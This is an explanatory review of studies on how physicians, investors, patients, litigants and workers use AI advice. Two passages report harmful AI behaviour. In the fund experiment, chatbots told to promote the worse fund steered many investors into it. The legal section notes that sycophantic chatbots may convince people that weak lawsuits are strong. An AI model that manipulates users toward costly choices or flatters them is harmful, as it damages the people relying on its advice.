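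In a second trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians to make decisions about managing patients, such as which treatment to start. This time, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The two trials show that physicians can gain from using a language model, though they didn't clearly outperform the model alone in either one. Because the tasks differed, the better result in the second trial doesn't mean that physicians had learned to use the model.

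Much of the newer research compares models with physicians instead of giving physicians the models to use. In a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that included 76 real emergency cases, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, matched and often outperformed the doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one case in which the model read a patient's records and correctly flagged lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as the likely cause of the symptoms. Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026) reports the same comparison. A model this good could provide a valuable second opinion, but that depends on how doctors use it.

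### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a stronger system, MAI-DxO, which can start with only part of the case. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask the patient and which tests to order. It revises its list of possible diagnoses after each result.

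The hardest test used 304 of the unusually difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The choice of baseline mattered a good deal. Physicians without reference materials scored only 22% on the hard cases, according to Park's Korean news report *"Better than a doctor"* (2026). Microsoft's comparison a year earlier was less generous. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the company's system could diagnose up to 85% of such cases. The 21 physicians in that test got 19.9% right, but they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to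 The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

These results are strong evidence that AI can substitute for a generalist's diagnostic reasoning on written cases, but weaker evidence about specialists. Park cites the news site TechCrunch's criticism that a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to a specialist or a team. Generalists facing a rare disease outside their field are closer to the novices in other experiments than to the experts, so it isn't surprising that they have a lot to gain.

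How much they would gain is something the comparison can't tell us, because no physician used MAI-DxO. The scores do set limits. If the physicians and the AI faced the same cases, the figures out of 100 must lie in these ranges:

| Cases out of 100 | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician alone | 36 | 47 |
| AI alone | 83 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 47 to 64 | 33 to 53 |
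| Only the physician right | 0 to 17 | 0 to 20 |
| Best possible team | 83 to 100 | 80 to 100 |

The AI could correct a physician in at least 47 of every 100 hard cases. The physician could correct the AI in anywhere from 0 to 17, so we can't tell from the scores whether the two together could do better than either alone. To narrow the range, Microsoft would need to report how often the physicians were right when the AI was wrong.

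Even then, we wouldn't know how physicians would respond to the AI's advice. A physician who has just thought of a common disease may dismiss the rare one the AI suggests, or accept a wrong suggestion of a rare disease because the AI argues for it so fluently. Who chooses the questions and tests could also matter. If the AI does, the physician will see only the evidence it requested and may miss other clues. But the AI may never receive the result it needs if the physician chooses.

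The test also left out most of the private information a doctor gets from meeting a patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and didn't establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, which could answer some of these questions if it includes both physicians who use the system and physicians who don't.

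### Do experts under-rely and novices over-rely?

Researchers often say that experts trust AI too little and novices trust it too much. Some of the evidence for this comes from outside medicine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites this result and a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues. In that study, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

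The loss of accuracy is the important part of the result about forecasters. Experts should give advice less weight than laypeople do, because they know more. Doing so is a mistake only when giving the advice more weight would have made them more accurate.

By that standard, the medical evidence supports the first half of the claim on average. The chest radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, even after the researchers accounted for what the radiologists already knew. In the four studies by Campagner and colleagues that showed no complementarity, clinicians also rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it.

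But experts also over-rely on AI advice. The very experienced mammogram readers got most images wrong when the advice was wrong, and the radiologists in the later breast imaging experiment gave up a correct rating a third of the time. The chest radiologists shifted their assessments towards uncertain AI predictions that should not have changed them. They relied on the AI too little when it added new information and too much when it didn't, so no single level of trust would correct both errors.

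The second half of the claim is better supported for trainees and inexperienced readers, who were the easiest to mislead in the mammogram study. But this doesn't mean they should trust AI less overall, as the hundred-case example showed.

Whether people reject AI advice may depend more on their confidence than on their expertise. In its review, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention* treats people's belief in their own competence as the main reason they reject advice. The chest X-ray results partly fit this, since well-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than equally accurate colleagues who misjudged their own accuracy. If so, a confident novice could reject useful advice as the experts in these studies do, and an expert who knows the limits of their knowledge could avoid that mistake.

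Confidence and trust change over time. In the paper's experiment on financial decisions, people who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as the session went on, even though all of it was sound. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, acceptance rose over two years. The people in the financial experiment never found out whether the AI had been right, but a radiologist can sometimes learn this from a patient's next scan.

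## How laypeople respond to financial advice from AI

People who take financial advice seldom learn whether it was good, because a sensible portfolio can lose money and an overpriced fund can make money, depending on the market. Someone with financial training can check the reasoning instead, but laypeople often can't, so they have to decide how far to follow the advice from clues such as who gave it, how well it is argued and how close it is to what they already had in mind.

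Researchers measure influence by how far people move towards a recommendation. If someone plans to put 20% of their savings in shares, an AI suggests 60% and they settle on 40%, they have moved half the way. To tell whether the change leaves them better off, researchers also need a standard for a good decision, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Many financial choices have no such standard because the best option depends on how much risk a person is willing to take.

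### Two recommendations for the same pension

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 with workplace pensions in which the employee bears the investment risk. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. They earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $20), based on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

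Each participant saw one of two fixed recommendations, chosen at random. The recommendations came from two OpenAI models from 2024, given the same prompt and product facts. GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money in high-risk products, while GPT-4o recommended 20%.

About 37% of the difference between the models' recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. People who saw the aggressive model's advice held 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products than those who saw the cautious model's advice. Their expected return was 1.2 points higher, and the standard deviation of their returns, a measure of risk, was 2.1 points higher.

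This happened mostly because many people moved part of the way. 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, the people who revised made about half of the suggested change, along with other changes the AI hadn't suggested. Going halfway is a reasonable hedge for someone who can't tell whether the adviser knows better, though it gives up part of the benefit when the advice is good.

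To judge whether the portfolios improved, Choi and colleagues used the Sharpe ratio, which measures how much extra return an investor gets for each unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on a safe product) / standard deviation of returns

The safe product in the experiment returned 0.83% a year. The paper's method gives these values for the two recommendations:

| | Cautious | Aggressive |
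|---|---:|---:|
| Expected return per year | 2.85% | 5.98% |
| Standard deviation | 3.32% | 9.58% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The aggressive portfolio has about twice the expected return but nearly three times the risk, so its ratio is slightly lower.

The experiment shows that AI advice changed how much risk people took, but not whether it made them better investors. The final portfolios of the two groups had no detectable difference in Sharpe ratio, but the recommendations had similar ratios to begin with, and every participant received one, so there was no unadvised group. The ratios also assume that the products' returns are uncorrelated. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the aggressive recommendation has the higher ratio.

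Half of the participants also read a short rationale for the recommendation. In that group, the difference between final portfolios was 41% of the difference between the recommendations, compared with 32% among those who saw only the numbers. The gap between the two groups was not statistically significant, so a rationale may have a modest effect or none.

Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved their portfolios 14% of the way to the recommendation, while everyone else moved theirs 26%. However, some of them may have adopted this belief to justify a decision they had already made.

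### Experience, influence and trust

If people resist advice because they know something about the subject, those with less experience should follow it more closely. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested this with 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with the language model GPT-5.4 and then ranked them again.

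The researchers told the AI to argue for one of the six possible rankings of the companies, assigned in rotation. Its arguments used real data, but the ranking carried no information about which company was the better investment. Even so, 47% of participants changed their ranking.

The researchers compared the 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert:

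| | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| Average movement towards the AI (4 at most) | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| How influenced they felt (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 4.29 |
| Rise in confidence (100-point scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Moral trust in the AI (0 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.46 |

Less experienced people moved further towards the AI, but neither of the first two differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. The other three did. The evidence that less experienced people felt more influenced and gained more confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that they changed their minds more.

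The more experienced group rated the AI higher on moral trust, meaning that they saw it as more ethical and sincere, but they adjusted less in response to its advice. An investor can believe that an adviser is honest and still prefer their own analysis.

The groups are a rough guide to expertise because people rated their own experience, and only nine chose "expert". Everyone had invested before, so nobody was a complete layperson. The comparison was exploratory, and participants had no money at stake. Because there was no correct ranking, the study can't show whether the experienced investors were right to hold back.

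People's opinions of the AI poorly predicted whether they followed its advice. Tying the AI's arguments to participants' circumstances, such as their job, income and household, increased the share who changed their ranking, from 35% to 59%. These participants did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or its ranking as more correct, but they did notice that it had influenced them more.

### How people rate AI, expert and peer advice

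Studies that only ask people what they think of advice may miss much of its effect, but they can show what kind of advice appeals to people. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) asked 285 American adults to rate advice on everyday money problems. Each piece of advice came in three styles with the same facts, numbers and recommendation: the neutral analysis of an AI assistant, the structured guidance of a certified financial planner and the informal stories of an online forum.

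People rated the planner's style higher than the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice, but not on how well the advice acknowledged risk. The differences were small to medium (0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations). Forum-style advice was the easiest to read, but people thought its source was less knowledgeable than the AI and were no more willing to follow it.

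Even when the advice had no source label, people preferred the planner's style on eight of the ten ratings. Correct labels changed little, but people rated the overall quality of AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when a label falsely attributed it to a planner than when it had no label.

The substance of the advice was the same in all three styles, so none of these preferences could lead anyone to better advice. They show how much people who can't assess the content may rely on presentation. However, the researchers created the styles for the experiment, and a current chatbot can easily write like a planner if asked.

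### When a banker has the final say

Kapadia and colleagues measured intentions, but a real banker's involvement can also change what customers do with their money. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans.

An AI used seven facts about each loan to predict whether the borrower would default. Then 27 bank advisers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and made their final recommendations. Those recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

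The researchers chose ten loans to show to customers and used the bankers' most common final advice on each. The bankers and the AI disagreed about whether to invest in two of the loans, but each gave correct advice on seven. The bankers had therefore corrected one of the AI's mistakes and made one mistake where the AI was right.

The study analysed 130 customers at two branches, 87 of them in its main comparison. For each loan, customers received €100 to invest or keep. They decided once alone and once with advice, and had a chance of being paid for one of their decisions. Customers were more likely to follow advice that they knew came from a banker working with an AI than advice from the AI alone. On the four loans where the advice was identical, they followed it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without. Across all ten loans, the estimated difference was 15.5 percentage points.

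Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%, with the gain almost entirely from riskier loans. The estimate uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives extra weight to avoiding very low payoffs, so it doesn't mean that customers earned 45% more euros on average.

An expert can help customers without improving the advice, by getting them to follow it more often. Customers have only two options, so if the advice is right on 70 loans in 100, following it gives 70 good decisions and doing the opposite gives 30. Following it on an extra 15.5 loans in every 100 would therefore lead to about 6 more good decisions, assuming the advice is as accurate on those loans as on the rest. If the advice were right on only 40 loans in 100, the same extra trust would lead to about 3 more bad decisions.

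Customers seem to have followed the banker for emotional reassurance, especially when they were unsure of their own decisions, rather than because they expected better advice. The other 43 customers received the bankers' advice without learning that an AI had helped, and followed it about as often. In a later online experiment with 87 people, the advice and its stated accuracy were the same with and without a banker, but people followed it more with the banker, by about 7 points. They did so even though they had expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time, and were later told that the advice was 70% accurate.

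These bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI, so they had none of the private information that loan officers can get by talking to a borrower. A bank that tested only the accuracy of its advice would conclude that the bankers added nothing. They could still be worth their cost if the AI gives good advice that customers would otherwise ignore. But customers can't easily tell whether a banker has examined the advice or only signed it. If the AI gets worse and the banker doesn't notice, the banker's reassurance will increase the harm.

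### Chatbots that help and chatbots that sell

A bank may also profit from giving bad advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot promotes the wrong product. Online participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

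Because the funds grow at the same rate, the better one is whichever leaves more after fees:

amount left = (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

Someone who invests 50 units keeps 43.7 with Fund A (48 × 0.91) and 42.7 with Fund B (44 × 0.97). Someone who invests 100 units keeps 89.2 with Fund A and 91.2 with Fund B. Fund A is better for investments of up to 66 units and Fund B for 67 or more, regardless of how the index performs.

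Among people who received no advice, 64% chose the better fund. Other people discussed the choice with a human adviser or a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers told each chatbot which fund to promote and paid each human adviser a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other |
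|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The same technology can therefore lead people to avoid an expensive fund or to buy it. The model could give good advice, since it found the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked for it. The chatbot would do more good than harm here only if it promoted the better fund to at least 56% of investors.

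Both chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the untrained advisers. The comparison with professionals is less certain because that group was small and its members reported their own profession. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Merkle (2025), in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Kapadia and colleagues did find a preference for a planner's style, but they compared carefully matched texts. In a live conversation, human advisers have to come up with their own arguments, and some will do it badly.

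Disclosing the conflict of interest gave investors no detectable protection. People using the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could gain from their choice, but they followed its advice as readily as the neutral chatbot's. The disclosure didn't say which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell whether the bank's interests matched their own.

The effect of advice also depended on how well people chose without it. The researchers separated those who invested enough for Fund B to be better from those who invested less. The first group had higher financial literacy on average. These are the results for the neutral chatbot:

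| Chose the better fund | Fund A better (invested less) | Fund B better (invested more) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No advice | 28% | 88% |
| Chatbot promoted the better fund | 74% | 95% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse fund | 16% | 48% |

Good advice helped the weaker group far more, as the hundred-case example would suggest, while bad advice hurt the stronger group more because more of them were right to begin with. But the stronger group may not have understood the fees much better. Without advice, 88% of them chose Fund B, and so did 72% of the weaker group. Many people in both groups may have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be the right choice for those who invested more. Someone who chose correctly for that reason will find it hard to answer a chatbot that argues for the other fund.

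The chatbot received the investor's amount and both sets of fees automatically, so nobody could get bad advice by leaving out a fact, as people often do with chatbots. Investors could also have checked the recommendation with the calculation above, but they had little reason to, since with average growth the wrong fund would have cost them less than 10 pence. Over decades of saving for retirement, a small difference in fees can cost far more. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms screen their systems' recommendations for products that are worse than an available alternative in every circumstance, which would protect customers who don't do the calculation themselves.

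## Why laypeople often fail to get the right answer from a capable model

Unlike the investors in the fund experiment, someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach pain or a dispute with a landlord has to supply the facts and may not know which ones matter.

To get a large benefit from a capable model, laypeople must report the facts the answer depends on, ask a question that invites a useful reply, recognise the right answer among several, and act on it. In an ordinary consultation, a doctor or lawyer does much of this for them. If a layperson working alone gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four go right only 41% of the time, even if the model never makes a mistake.

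### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about complaints people might notice at home, such as a sudden severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

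Participants worked through one or two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list.

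The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
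| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using them named a relevant condition much less often and chose the right course of action somewhat less often.

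They also did no better than the control group. The two groups did not detectably differ in the course of action they chose, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it named one at most about 48% of the time.

Most of the control group, though, had help from a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore shows that these chatbots were no better than what people already use, but it doesn't show whether they are better than no help at all. The control group may have done better because health websites list the symptoms of each condition, so readers can compare them with their own. A chatbot may name a condition without giving the reader an easy way to check it.

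### Where the information got lost

Some of the loss happened before the models answered. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

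Leaving out one detail can completely change a model's advice. Two participants given a scenario of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs too, and a careful doctor would have asked the second person how the headache began, so the failure was partly the model's.

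Participants' questions also limited the models' answers. Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Models working alone had to name all the relevant conditions, whereas a participant might ask only what to do. Some of the fall from 95% to 69% may therefore reflect cases where nobody asked the model for a diagnosis, even though it had enough information to make one.

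More than half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Two participants explained their decisions as if the AI were a human adviser, and one of them said it seemed "pretty confident".

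The models also made mistakes that could have confused anyone. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct answer but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In another, the model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants coped well with errors. One steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

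People with some medical training may find this easier. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who had a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how much the training helped. But medical students know which symptoms doctors use to tell diseases apart, which should help them question a model and judge its reply.

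### Whether newer models would do better

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are far behind those of 2026. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main reason people failed to name a relevant condition. When the older models had the whole scenario, they already named one close to 100% of the time. Newer models could still help people a great deal by asking better questions and making the most important advice harder to miss. They may well do both, but we can't tell from scores on written cases.

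Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for testing real people, and neither worked well. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. They also had GPT-4o play the patient, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, nearly twice the rate of real people. Its success on a scenario did not predict how well real people named conditions in that scenario, and only weakly predicted their choice of action.

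Medical exam questions skip the hardest part for a layperson, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts and written them down. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and argues that researchers should test a patient's first contact with a model separately. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training, because learning to continue a text doesn't by itself teach a model to notice what the text leaves out. Both papers, published in the summer of 2026, still relied on the Oxford trial for evidence about real users.

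The trial has other limits. Participants read about their symptoms instead of feeling them and earned £2.25 for taking part. A person in real pain would probably try harder, but might also be frightened and wouldn't have a written description to consult.

### Going to court without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

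These cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from people starting lawsuits rather than defending against them. It was largest in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need specialist knowledge for much longer.

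One would expect this if chatbots had made it easier to write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. But court records don't show who used a chatbot, so researchers have to look for signs of AI in the text.

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and too few by people without a lawyer, so 18% is not an estimate of how many laypeople use AI.

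*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied 2.8 million filings and then looked more closely at 12,842 complaints by people representing themselves ("pro se"). The study ranked each complaint on three features: how uniform its sentence lengths are, how varied its vocabulary is, and how often it uses words common in AI-generated text. It flagged complaints whose average rank was above the 75th percentile.

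Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share flagged in earlier years. The remaining increase was 13.9 percentage points for complaints written from scratch and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. The measure misses people who used a chatbot for advice but wrote their complaints themselves.

### What the timing can prove

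ChatGPT became available to the whole country at once, so there is no similar group without access to compare against. Shah and Levy say their study can't show that AI caused the rise. They found a long period of stability followed by a sharp break in nearly every state, which rules out purely local explanations.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) used prisoners as a comparison group because they generally have much less access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases between fiscal 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. A change in filing fees or a backlog at a particular court would affect both groups, so it couldn't easily explain the gap.

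Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because about 90% of their cases already involved someone without a lawyer, which left little room for an increase. Among people outside prison, the share of such cases rose by only 5.2 points over the same years, so some of the 6.6 points seems to come from a fall among prisoners. A change that affected only people outside prison, such as higher legal fees, could also produce this pattern.

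Self-representation didn't increase in California's small claims courts, where a complaint is a one-page form and a chatbot has little to write. This and the growing amount of AI text make it likely that AI caused a good part of the rise in self-representation elsewhere, though nobody can yet say how much.

### More citations but no better results

The complaints that Cohen-Sasson's method flagged looked more professional. Among complaints written from scratch, the flagged ones had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. In cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

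The gap in dismissals probably makes AI look worse than it is. Flagged complaints became a larger share of the total over time, so flagged cases tend to be more recent. The recent cases that have already ended are mostly those that ended quickly, many through early dismissal. The method also flags people who left the chatbot's style largely unchanged, and they may have been less careful than those who rewrote the text.

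Shah and Levy reduced the timing problem by looking only at the first 180 days of each case. Among cases without a lawyer that ended in that time, results changed little overall. Dismissals rose from about 60% before AI to 63% after it, and settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, while clear wins stayed below 1%.

The success rate of lawsuits can stay flat even if AI helps the people who file them, because AI may also lead people with weaker cases to file. Suppose that 1,000 people used to file each year and 100 of them got a settlement or a favourable judgment. AI then raises that group's chance of success from 10% to 12% and leads another 800 people to file weaker cases, with a 7.5% chance. Now 120 of the original group and 60 of the newcomers succeed. The success rate is still 10%, or 180 of 1,800 people.

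The same 10% could also result if the chatbot improves nobody's chances and brings in cases as strong as the old ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to judge the strength of each case separately from its result. Either way, more people are getting something, since settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The newcomers who got nothing may have spent months and a $405 filing fee on a case they had little chance of winning.

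Explanations other than selection are also plausible. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and extra citations can't make up for missing facts. The plaintiff knows what happened but, like the person with gallstones, may not know which details matter. Cohen-Sasson adds that chatbots tend to agree with their users (sycophancy) and may convince someone that a weak case is strong. A lawyer who thought the case was hopeless would usually say so.

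### Letting the model ask the questions

If laypeople don't know what to report, the model could ask them. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models can do this in Chinese civil law.

A small study tested what people leave out when they describe a legal problem. Eight law students and eight students from other fields each read about real cases for two minutes, then described them from memory as if asking for legal help. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that decided the disputes, while the others included 68.1%, although their descriptions were nearly as long. The researchers also gave incomplete accounts to three language models. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the responses mentioned that important facts were missing, and many simply predicted the verdict.

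The main test used 432 court judgments. For each one, the researchers prepared one complete consultation and one that left out facts crucial to the dispute. They told ten models to ask for missing facts when necessary, one question at a time. Claude Opus 5 did best at asking useful questions, but in about a quarter of the incomplete cases it asked no useful question in either of two attempts.

The models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers it the most.

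| | Incomplete account | After up to three rounds of questions | Complete account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions helped, but these models recovered only 26% to 40% of the performance they lost when facts were missing. Across all ten models, scores after questioning averaged 23.84% lower than with complete accounts.

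The choice of question mattered a great deal. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 when its questions brought out the crucial facts. When its questions missed them, it scored 0.386, which is worse than if it had asked nothing. Asking more questions therefore does not necessarily make a model a better interviewer.

The clients in LexPilot were simulated by another language model, which answered from the key facts. A real client might misunderstand the question, forget a date or leave out something embarrassing. Simulated patients did much better than real people in the Oxford trial, so LexPilot's results may be too optimistic. But a lawyer can ask far more than three questions, and a longer interview might recover more of the missing facts.

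LexPilot also measures only whether the model reaches the right answer, not whether the client would recognise that answer or act on it. In the Oxford trial, most of the loss came after the model had given a correct suggestion. A model that asks good questions can do the part of an expert's job that comes before the advice. To replace the rest, it would also have to give a clear recommendation and explain it well enough for a layperson to follow.

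Tools that ask questions are already in wide use. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a free symptom checker, over 28 weeks in 2025. Users could choose between a fixed questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The study recorded the tool's advice and what people said they would do next, but these data can't show whether the advice was right.

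Trials in real courts could provide better evidence. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes a project with the Los Angeles Superior Court, where about 14% of tenants facing eviction in 2023 had lawyers, compared with nearly 92% of landlords. Stanford researchers are running a randomised trial of clearer eviction notices with text-message reminders. They are also piloting an AI tool that collects information from people and directs them to legal help. They have not yet announced results.

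In 2023, more than half of the tenants in these cases never filed a response, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a court can enter when the other side doesn't respond. Even a chatbot that asks good questions can't help tenants who never open it. Another of the Stanford tools helps court staff look for legal errors in a default judgment before the court enters it, so it doesn't depend on the tenant.

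## How gains at work differ between novices and experienced workers

People at work often use AI to draft emails, contracts or computer code, not just to answer questions, and then decide what to keep. They usually know what the task is and have the documents for it, unlike many people who face a court case alone.

An AI-written draft can narrow the gap between novices and experienced workers, because the model has learned from the work of skilled people and its text reflects some of their habits. But the gap can widen if only skilled workers can direct the AI well and notice its mistakes.

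Suppose a novice's report would score 50 out of 100 and an expert's would score 80. An AI writes a draft that would score 75. The novice submits it unchanged and the expert improves it to 88, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 13. On a harder assignment, the AI's draft looks just as polished but would score only 40. The novice submits it anyway, while the expert sees the problem and writes their own report, which scores 80, so the gap grows to 40 points.

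### Customer support

The best-known evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experienced workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who studied the rollout of a GPT-based assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved about 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced hardly gained, according to the summary by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The result fits the idea that the assistant passed on the practices of the strongest agents.

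A newer experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba found that AI may also make some strong agents worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience who handled returns, refunds and similar problems by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

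Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The assistant could make the conversation smoother, but it couldn't offer a refund that company rules didn't allow, and customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

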